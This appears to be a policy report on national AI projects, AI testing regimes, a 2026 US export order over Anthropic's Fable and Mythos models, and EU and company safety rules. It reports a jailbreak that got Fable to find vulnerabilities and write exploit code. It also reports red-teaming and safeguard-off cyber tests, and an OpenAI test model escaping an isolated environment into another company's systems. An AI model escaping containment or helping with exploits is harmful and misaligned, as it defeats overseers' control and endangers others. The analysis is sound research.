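Staff also tested the models by hand for help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought justified delaying the release. An automated test gave similar results in English and the other languages tested, which is reassuring, but it covered only 12 languages and the team had fine-tuned Apertus in 149.

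Full openness lets outsiders check this work. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that researchers without a model's training data can only observe its answers and cannot verify its developer's safety claims. They also warn that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because testing requires steady funding that volunteers cannot supply.

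Most outside checks of Apertus so far have covered matters other than safety. The OSAI Index rates how completely developers document and release their models, not whether they are safe. The Swiss broadcaster's international service found that Apertus reproduced the biases of large commercial systems (Ibrahim, 2025, *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*). Publishing the training data had made the causes of bias easier to study but not removed them.

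Criminals could also misuse Apertus. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, notes that the abilities that make open models useful for defending against cyberattacks could also help attackers. Apertus's low coding scores limit the danger for now, because an attacker could download a more capable model from Alibaba or Moonshot. Full openness is easier to defend while Apertus is weak, and the case for it will need reviewing if the team makes the model much stronger.

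### Ticino's translation tool

The best evidence that compliance wins customers comes from Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton whose officials translate many sensitive documents. They are allowed to use online tools such as DeepL but sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first. Artificialy, a local company, fine-tuned the small version of Apertus for translation, and the canton installed it in its own data centre. About 100 employees were to try it first.

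CNAS cites this as a case in which a national model translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout. The published scores, which come from Artificialy's own tests, support a narrower claim:

| Model | Translation score |
|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, fine-tuned for translation | 94% |
| Apertus 70B, as released | 92% |
| Llama Scout | 91.4% |
| Apertus 8B, as released | 90% |

Before fine-tuning, the small Apertus model scored below Llama Scout. Llama Scout might have improved just as much with fine-tuning, but EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* gives no score for a fine-tuned version. The tests still show that a small public model can be good enough for a government's needs after cheap fine-tuning.

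Any open-weight model can run inside a government's data centre, so confidentiality alone did not require Apertus. Artificialy's tool had previously used Mixtral, a commercial open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Mixtral's training data is not public. Luca Gambardella, Artificialy's chief executive, said good test results were a prerequisite for choosing Apertus. Rudi Belotti, who manages systems for the canton, said its full openness was another important reason to switch.

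Belotti also said that the training data was not copyright-protected and that its owners had released it for AI training. This goes further than the team's own account. The team removed text from sites that had objected but kept text from sites that had said nothing, and much of that text is presumably under copyright. Buyers can evidently overestimate what a compliance claim covers, although in this case they can check the documentation.

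### Who else uses Apertus

*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus had more than four million downloads in its first year. That is a lot for a university project, but one person or automated system can download a model many times. The number also does not show whether users chose Apertus for its compliance.

Most of the users that the Apertus team names are Swiss, including Bajour, a Basel news outlet that uses the model to search parliamentary transcripts, and medical AI researchers at EPFL. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus to its AI assistant, Lumo, which gave the team its first direct feedback from ordinary use (Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*). The team had gone a year without such feedback, a common problem for developers who publish their models' weights.

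Public AI, a non-profit network, offers Apertus internationally. It set aside 115,000 processor-hours in at least five countries, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). That would keep only about 13 processors running for a year.

Poor quality has held Apertus back. Some early users called it "unusable". *Apertus vs GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet*, from the Singaporean education website iwant2study, compared the models on a long programming task, and Apertus repeatedly stopped before finishing. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, follows instructions better and can understand images and audio. Yet even in Switzerland, a chatbot about the city of Zurich still runs on an inexpensive OpenAI model, which its developer updated in 2026 while testing Apertus as an alternative (Liip's *Apertus 1.5*).

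Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The team wants to provide a base that other organisations can inspect and adapt.

### SEA-LION's foreign foundations

AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, the country's best-known public model, which serves 11 languages used in Southeast Asia, including Burmese, Khmer and Tamil. In December 2023 the government announced S$70 million (about US$52 million) for a wider effort to build language models for the region, with SEA-LION at its centre. The National Research Foundation, part of the prime minister's office, provided the money.

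AI Singapore trained its first models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, from scratch, then switched to adapting foreign open-weight models. It built version 2 on Meta's Llama and later versions on Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it added a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Adapting existing models let it spend its money on regional languages instead of repeating general training that larger companies had already done. Using several suppliers also makes Singapore less dependent on any one of them, or on either the United States or China.

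The disadvantage of adapting models from Meta, Google and Alibaba is that these companies have not released their full training data, so nobody can inspect SEA-LION as thoroughly as Apertus. Each SEA-LION model also inherits its base model's dangerous knowledge and safeguards. Researchers have found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless, so a developer who adapts a well-tested model still has to repeat the safety tests.

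The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat built models in their Sahabat-AI family on Singapore's SEA-LION. Its command of Indonesian was an obvious reason to choose it, so their choice is evidence of demand for local languages but little evidence of demand for safety.

AI Singapore also publishes SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages that any developer can use. The safety part mainly checks whether a model recognises toxic text. This is useful where English tests miss local insults, but it does not measure whether a model would help with weapons or cyberattacks.

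### AI Verify

Singapore has had more influence through testing. In 2022 two government agencies launched AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to check their own AI systems against 11 principles, including safety, fairness and human oversight. It combines software tests with questions about how a company manages its AI. A bank could use it to see whether a lending model treats men and women differently and to record who can overrule the model.

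The original software could not test chatbots or other generative AI. Project Moonshot, released in 2024, runs standard tests on language models and helps people search for prompts that produce harmful answers.

Singapore's government made AI Verify open-source in 2023 and set up a foundation to develop it. Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce were among the foundation's leading members at launch, when more than 60 other organisations also joined. Membership shows that foreign companies are interested in the toolkit, but does not prove that they test their most important products with it. It also gives companies some influence over the tests they may later take.

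Singapore has tried to make the results useful in other countries. Officials worked with the American standards agency, NIST, to show which parts of AI Verify correspond to NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and published a similar comparison with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A company that has done the work for AI Verify can reuse much of it for the NIST framework or the ISO standard, and vice versa. This reduces the incompatibility that CSET expects from separate national systems.

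AI Verify still has no pass mark. A company can test a system, dislike the results and release it anyway without telling anyone. The toolkit gives companies a common way to measure AI, but a regulator or customer would have to decide what result is good enough.

In 2025 the foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies, several of them foreign. This was closer to outside auditing than self-testing is. The companies tested finished applications, such as tools for hospitals and banks, rather than the underlying frontier models. An application's owner can usually add filters or stop using a model, but cannot change how OpenAI or Google trained it.

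Singapore has reached frontier developers more directly through red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In late 2024, it organised a challenge for participants from nine Asian countries to test models from Anthropic, Meta and the Canadian company Cohere, as well as SEA-LION, for cultural bias. Participants often elicited biased responses in local languages. Large developers had less commercial reason to pay for such tests, so Singapore probably funded some testing that would not otherwise have happened. Singapore also leads joint tests by government safety institutes.

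### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference of more than 100 AI researchers, including academics from leading American and Chinese universities and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The next month they published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

"The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities" divides the work into three areas: assessing risk, for example by measuring dangerous capabilities; building systems that reliably do what people intend; and monitoring and controlling those systems after release, in case the earlier work fails. It also identifies subjects on which rivals could cooperate because sharing the results would help everyone without giving away a commercial advantage.

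Public funding of that kind of research could speed up safety knowledge without the dangers of cheaper compute. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such knowledge makes restraint easier. A government that knows which findings rivals would share can fund the work behind them without helping any rival get ahead.

The Consensus is only a research agenda. It sets no limits, and neither companies nor governments promised to fund its priorities. Its main achievement was getting American and Chinese experts to agree on a detailed list while their governments were competing. Singapore was a natural host because it is a small state on good terms with both.

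### Whether small states can raise the standard

*Generative AI-Making and State-Making* (Wang, 2025) suggests why small states might act first. Because they are more exposed to changes in the international system, Wang expects their leaders to take AI competition more seriously, respond faster and accept higher costs. On this account, rivalry pushed Singapore to invest in AI, and the country focused on testing and standards because it could not outspend the largest countries.

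Critics object that these models and tools do not affect the companies that matter most. Apertus and SEA-LION are too weak to take many customers from OpenAI or Anthropic, so those companies lose little by ignoring how the Swiss document their data. AI Verify cannot make a frontier developer delay a release.

Defenders reply that small public projects set an example. Apertus shows that a developer training on 15 trillion tokens can respect opt-outs retroactively and publish its full method. A regulator can now cite it when a company says this is impossible. The company could still object that a 7 percent loss on some tests would hurt a business more than a university. Frontier developers still keep their training data secret.

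The argument is stronger for procurement, because governments can choose what they buy. *Searching for European Alternatives* (Sarkar, 2026) collects 22 cases since 2005 in which European public bodies decided to move away from dominant software. Before 2020, they mostly wanted to save money or avoid dependence on one supplier. Since then, they have more often cited digital sovereignty. In a separate analysis of online comments, Sarkar found that some businesses and consumers will also accept weaker software for that reason.

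This demand helps Apertus, but it favours local products whether or not they are safe. To encourage safety, public buyers would have to ask for safety tests, much as Ticino cared about training data. If enough of them did, companies such as Mistral would have a reason to publish more, even if the largest American developers did not.

Apertus may soon cross the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training calculations, where the Act's exemptions for open-source developers end. Version 1.5 added 2 trillion tokens of training, bringing the total to roughly 7.6 × 10^24 calculations. Training a model of the same size on about 5 trillion more tokens would take it past the threshold. The team would then have to show European regulators how it reduces the risks of a model that anyone can retrain.

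## The American order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users

In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign users of two leading American models, including users in allied countries. The cut-off lasted less than three weeks, but governments that had feared losing access to foreign AI now had a real case to cite.

### From the order to the return of access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable was for the general public, while Mythos, which refuses fewer requests, went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

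On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

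The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

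By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for testing them.

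### A new use of export law

The order was an "is-informed letter", in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send these letters without first publishing a rule, and has sent them to Nvidia about chips for China.

The letter to Anthropic relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

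Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found little precedent for using export control powers this way. Earlier AI rules had covered chips or a model's weights, but the letter appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item.

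The letter also treated remote use as an export. Someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it. Finally, the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner.

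Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The case was still open when the government lifted the controls, which left unsettled whether the department could impose them again.

### The case for the order

Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that an earlier preview had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. It also describes a July assessment in which British and American government testers compared leading closed models with Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.

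| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that ran an attacker's code, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results indicate what an attacker might gain from a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. Attackers could not get the same abilities by downloading the best open-weight model. If Fable's safeguards had really failed, withdrawing it would have reduced the danger, at least for some months.

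The government had few other ways to act quickly. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of new models before release, lasting up to 30 days, but expressly did not make approval compulsory. Officials may also have had unpublished information. The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) cites a Semafor report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to the model. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the controls on the company's response to problems with the release.

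The weakest part of the case is the bypass itself. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and an older Kimi model, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) warned that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government restored access after a fairly narrow repair.

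Nationality was also a poor measure of danger. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a hospital's security team in Seoul lost access. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, thinks it plausible that officials wanted to block the model for everyone and used export controls because they were available. Controls on foreign users also do nothing about accidents inside a laboratory. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

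Fortune (2026) raises a different possibility, that the order was aimed at Anthropic, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". The company was also in a legal dispute with the government over military uses of its models. But in the same month, officials reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the initial launch of GPT-5.6 to approved organisations. The concern about cyberattacks was therefore probably genuine, even if politics affected how harshly the government treated Anthropic.

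The order may have led to a common safety standard. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. Companies would use the scale voluntarily, but it could give governments a clearer basis for deciding when to intervene.

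### What other governments said

Abroad, many politicians took the order as proof that depending on American models is dangerous. The British government asked for an exemption and heard there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union opened talks with the White House. European organisations, reportedly including NATO, had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems and lost access without notice.

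In the European Commission's first response, a spokesperson said that the new models help with cyber-defence but also raise serious security concerns (Euronews, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called for cooperation and said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*).

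French reactions were sharper. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. Gabriel Attal, a presidential candidate, compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and other politicians wanted more support for the French developer Mistral. But Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe was better off without the models because their safeguards were inadequate.

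### What governments then funded

Government spending caused by the order is much harder to find. Several programmes that commentators linked to it were already under way.

| Programme | Timing | Connection with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund | Launched in April 2026 | None; it came first |
| The EU's Tech Sovereignty Package | Published on 3 June 2026 | None; the order only drew more attention to it |
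| Twelve model projects under the IndiaAI Mission | CNAS has tracked Sarvam's and BharatGen's since 2025 | Press coverage linked them to the order |
| South Korea's 4.7 trillion won frontier programme | Reported in September 2026 | Probably one of several reasons |

Think Digital Partners (2026) describes the British fund as a shift from traditional grants to investment in promising companies. The European package includes a new chips law and a system for grading how sovereign a cloud service is (DigiconAsia). Business Today (2026) presents India's 12 projects as an answer to the need for independence that the order had exposed, but gives no evidence that the government chose or enlarged them because of the order.

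South Korea is the strongest candidate. On 2 July, Kim and Han (2026) reported in *Government* a growing consensus in and around the science ministry that Korea needed its own frontier AI, and that people there saw the American cut-off as showing why. The ministry had not yet decided how much to spend. *South Korea weighs frontier AI project amid fears of tighter global controls* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said later that month that he was considering a frontier project because he expected a handful of countries to control access to the best models.

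However, Bae already wanted a Korean equivalent of Mythos about a month before the order, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Baek Gung-hoon*. When the 4.7 trillion won became public in September, *Government to Invest KRW 4.7 Trillion in Developing 'Global Frontier AI'* (Joo, 2026) attributed the spending to global companies' continued release of very powerful models. President Lee Jae Myung's budget also included about 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres in general (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). The order probably made the frontier programme easier to justify, and perhaps larger, but Korea might well have started it anyway.

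The CNAS index has too little data from after the order to settle the matter. The share of projects without a disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent, but the data end in June and cover at most 18 days after the order. Governments usually take months to plan a data centre or a model. CNAS does report that countries train models from scratch because they worry about losing access to foreign ones. That trend began well before June, so the order confirmed a fear they already had.

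### How a safety restriction can reduce control

Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut down attacks. Nobody can supervise an open-weight model this way once a user has downloaded it. If a restriction pushes buyers from Fable to such a model, the United States loses some of the control it was trying to use. The replacement may also be less safe. In the July tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

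A buyer can also turn to a national developer, which the US government cannot order to withdraw a model or run a test. A restriction meant to contain one dangerous model could therefore help create another developer able to build such a model. In Gan's model of competing labs, each additional lab near the frontier makes all the labs less willing to slow down.

How serious this is depends on who switches. A bank that moves its customer service to an open-weight model may help fund a developer beyond American control, but it does not become a cyber threat. Safety improves when an attacker has to settle for a weaker model. The June order probably did not last long enough to make many users of either kind switch. Shamir points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers comparable to Fable, remained available, and that most European businesses did not need Anthropic's best models.

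Most countries are also unlikely to produce new frontier developers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, or by 8 to 43 over three years. They advise smaller states to negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own hardware, keep open-weight models in reserve, share computing power with neighbours and fix basic security weaknesses. So for now, a restriction is more likely to increase the use of open-weight models than to create new frontier rivals, though South Korea's programme is the main exception.

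### The satellite navigation parallel

Satellite navigation is a precedent for duplicate national programmes. The United States built GPS for its armed forces and, until May 2000, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The European Union approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002, while China built BeiDou and India built NavIC. All three wanted a signal that the American military did not control.

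The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal two years before the Europeans approved Galileo, and in 2007 it announced that future satellites would not be able to degrade it. Europe continued with Galileo anyway, because the United States could still deny service in some other way. Restoring access to Fable after 19 days is similarly unlikely to persuade governments that they can rely on it.

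But a navigation system stays useful for decades, while a frontier model can fall behind within months. Galileo took 14 years from approval to its first services, whereas a company that lost access to Fable could download a substitute the same day. Duplicate satellite systems also made navigation more reliable for everyone, because phones now combine signals from several of them. Duplicate AI developers bring no comparable safety benefit, and each may release a dangerous model.

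### Whether sudden controls help China

Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so they could gain most when buyers lose confidence in American models. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model less than five weeks after the order. CNAS found almost no Chinese base models in national projects before 2025, but by mid-2026 projects in six countries, including Egypt, Thailand and Kazakhstan, were using them. CNAS urges Washington to make access to American AI more predictable, but does not mention the June order.

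Nearly all of that spread came before the order, so the order cannot explain it. Shamir notes that buyers often choose Chinese models because they are cheaper. But China is not a perfectly safe supplier either. Its draft export controls could hold back future open-weight releases, which supports Woodward and Rogoyski's warning that relying on open models is politically riskier than people assume. Buyers would still keep any model they had already downloaded, an assurance no American company offers for its best models.

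The argument is therefore stronger against sudden controls than against controls in general. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer knows the threshold. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. Foreign buyers could plan for such a rule, and a dangerous model would be less likely to reach the public before anyone objected.

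Some governments would still want guarantees, and Stanford FSI expects that where trust is lacking, these will depend on mutual leverage. Shamir recommends that Europe build data centres that American developers need, and coordinate with countries such as Japan and South Korea that supply parts of the chip industry. This might make the US government hesitate to impose another order. The US could still cut off access to the models, because the June order applied to foreign users wherever the servers were.

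## How foreign state funding figures in American and European rules and company policies

Most national AI programmes produce models too weak to compete with those of the leading developers. They could still lower safety standards if governments in the largest markets relaxed their own rules in response. The European Union has postponed part of its AI Act, which European officials attributed mainly to their own slow preparations. The United States has spent much of the time since January 2025 trying to remove AI rules. American officials openly cited China as a reason, although the Chinese developer that alarmed them most in early 2025 had no state investors at the time.

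### How Europe postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act puts many of its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems stand alone and serve sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending and education. Others are safety components of products that European law already regulates, such as lifts. All these providers must manage risks, keep records, control data quality and let people oversee the system.

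On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay these duties until technical standards or other guidance were ready to help companies comply. According to Niestadt (2026), *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, companies would have had six months to prepare stand-alone systems and 12 months to prepare systems in products after the Commission confirmed that this guidance was ready. The duties would have begun on a final date even without that confirmation.

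Member governments wanted fixed dates instead and agreed on this position in the Council on 13 March 2026. Two parliamentary committees took the same view five days later, by 101 votes to 9. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Garrigues, the final text appeared on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline.

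| Duty | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the tools were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the tools were ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |

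Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they rule out an earlier start. Under the Commission's plan, the duties on stand-alone systems would have begun in July 2027 if the tools had been ready that January.

The delay also lets more systems avoid the duties altogether. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that starts selling a type of high-risk system before the deadline can generally keep selling it without complying, unless it significantly changes the design. A company could launch a hiring program in November 2027 and sell it for years under the old rules. On the original timetable, it would have had to make the program comply from the start.

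### The reasons Europe gave

European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" that turn the Act's general duties into technical instructions. If a company follows them, regulators presume that it complies with the law. Without them, each company must decide for itself what counts as adequate accuracy or oversight, and a regulator may later disagree.

These standards were late, and several countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission emphasised both problems when explaining its proposal, and legislators did the same in the recitals, the opening paragraphs of the final regulation that give the reasons for it.

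| Reason | Commission's proposal | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing standards and guidance | A main reason for the delay | A main reason for the new dates |
| Late national authorities | A main reason for the delay | A main reason for the new dates |
| Cost | Late preparation could greatly raise the cost of complying | The same argument |
| Competitiveness | A general aim of the wider package | A reason to help companies that face overlapping rules |
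| Foreign rivals | None named among the reasons | None named in the recitals |

Foreign competition was part of the political background. Niestadt quotes a report in which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned that excessive regulation can hold back European companies "compared to other blocs". His warning was about regulation in general, not AI subsidies. The Commission also wants to make the EU a global leader in AI. Officials may have worried about American and Chinese developers without saying so in a legal text, but the missing standards were a real problem and could have caused a delay even without foreign rivals.

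The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between 68 million and 204 million euros a year, a small amount by the standards of the AI industry. The higher figure equals about seven hours of private AI investment in the United States at the 2025 rate. A larger saving, 222.75 million euros, was to come from dropping companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but the final regulation restored a weaker version of that duty.

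Some of the companies that wanted a delay were American. The trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for exactly the two high-risk dates that became law. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, called the proposal a step forward but warned that simpler rules would not make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, and it wanted public bodies to favour European suppliers. The delay would have been a poor way to protect European companies from subsidised foreign rivals, because the delayed rule binds those rivals too.

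Consumer and civil rights groups opposed the delay and criticised the Commission for treating the changes as minor. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, so there is no full official estimate of the harm the delay might cause.

The amendment did not postpone the duties on large-scale risks, which are the most important ones for frontier models. European legislators would have relaxed these duties first if they had wanted to help a company such as Mistral compete with foreign developers.

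The amendment also made some rules stricter. It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has taken reasonable measures to prevent this. It also gave the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, built the underlying general-purpose model. Corporate groups that develop both the model and the system will mostly face one regulator, which can investigate and fine them, instead of up to 27 national ones.

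The postponement therefore clearly weakened binding law, but there is little evidence that another country's state funding caused it. Pressure from the US government is a more plausible foreign influence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how the Trump administration has pressed allies to regulate AI more lightly.

### China as an argument in Washington

From its first week, the Trump administration cited competition as a central reason to deregulate. On 23 January 2025, three days after DeepSeek released R1, Trump signed an executive order directing officials to review the Biden administration's AI policies and change or cancel those that hindered American dominance. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off", and that authoritarian governments were using stolen AI to strengthen their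 armed forces and surveillance.

Companies used similar language when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan in March. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google said that policy would decide the outcome of a global competition. OpenAI also asked for relief from US states' AI laws and called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". This is one of the most direct attempts to use Chinese state funding as an argument for lighter American rules. But DeepSeek had no known state investors until 15 months later. Cheap computing power from Chinese cities may have helped it indirectly, but the argument relied mainly on competition from a strong private Chinese company.

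In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China, but the Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1.

The administration continued without Congress. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), called for the United States to innovate faster than its competitors and "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The order against state AI laws followed in December. In 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Congress had not enacted it by July.

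It is difficult to tell how much China influenced these decisions. Technology companies would have disliked 50 sets of state rules even if no Chinese company had built a good model, and the administration favoured deregulation in many other industries. There was little federal AI law to repeal, so the more likely effect was regulatory chill: the China argument helped to prevent new federal rules, while California and other states went ahead with their own.

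The same fear has led to stricter controls. American officials cited China when they restricted chip sales, required G42 to accept monitoring and, reportedly, cut off foreign users' access to Fable and Mythos. Competition with China has made the United States more careful about who can use American AI, but less willing to regulate how American companies build it.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising four layers of safety controls and audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the audits include external ones.

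As Gan points out, the Accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. A company that fails an audit may be embarrassed, but the Accord itself imposes no fine and cannot stop a release. Audits could still reduce danger by finding weak security or showing that a company has skipped a promised test, but they do not change what a company gains by finishing first.

All six companies are American, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Korean developers have made no commitments under the Accord, so it is not yet a common safety standard. It could become one if foreign buyers demanded the same audits or other governments copied them.

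Even so, the Accord marks a change from early 2025, when the administration treated most safety rules as obstacles. It now supports voluntary audits for the most advanced AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance said at the signing that the government preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was also considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine. Legal force would matter more than any of the promises, because a company could no longer drop them when a competitor did.

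### Company clauses about careless competitors

A company's own safety policy may allow it to lower its standards. Policies from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all take account of what competitors do, but in different ways.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

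The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that the company's adoption of the measures it describes may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, because one company's precautions do little for society if others take none. The framework does not name an event that would trigger a change or promise to announce one.

Anthropic's policy used to have a clause much like OpenAI's. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It promised instead to match or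 exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was ahead of them and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

None of the three companies appears to have announced that it lowered a particular safeguard under one of these clauses. Anthropic came closest by rewriting the policy itself, partly because of competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act on safety and that politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. If so, the American argument about foreign competition indirectly affected a company's safety promises, even though Congress had rejected the moratorium.

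The clauses do not distinguish between state-funded and private competitors. The developers most likely to trigger them are the companies' American rivals, which are closest to them in capability. Some of these rivals have taken Gulf money, but they have relied mostly on private investors and would be competing even without the Gulf funding.

Kimi K3 is the best test of whether leading companies could use a state-funded model as an excuse to weaken their own safeguards. Its developer, Moonshot, has state investors, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the July tests. But K3 was much worse at these attacks than the leading closed models. If OpenAI weakened the safeguards on a much stronger model, attackers would gain abilities they could not get from K3, and OpenAI's own conditions should forbid this. Leading companies would therefore have this excuse only once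 a state-funded model was nearly as dangerous as theirs.

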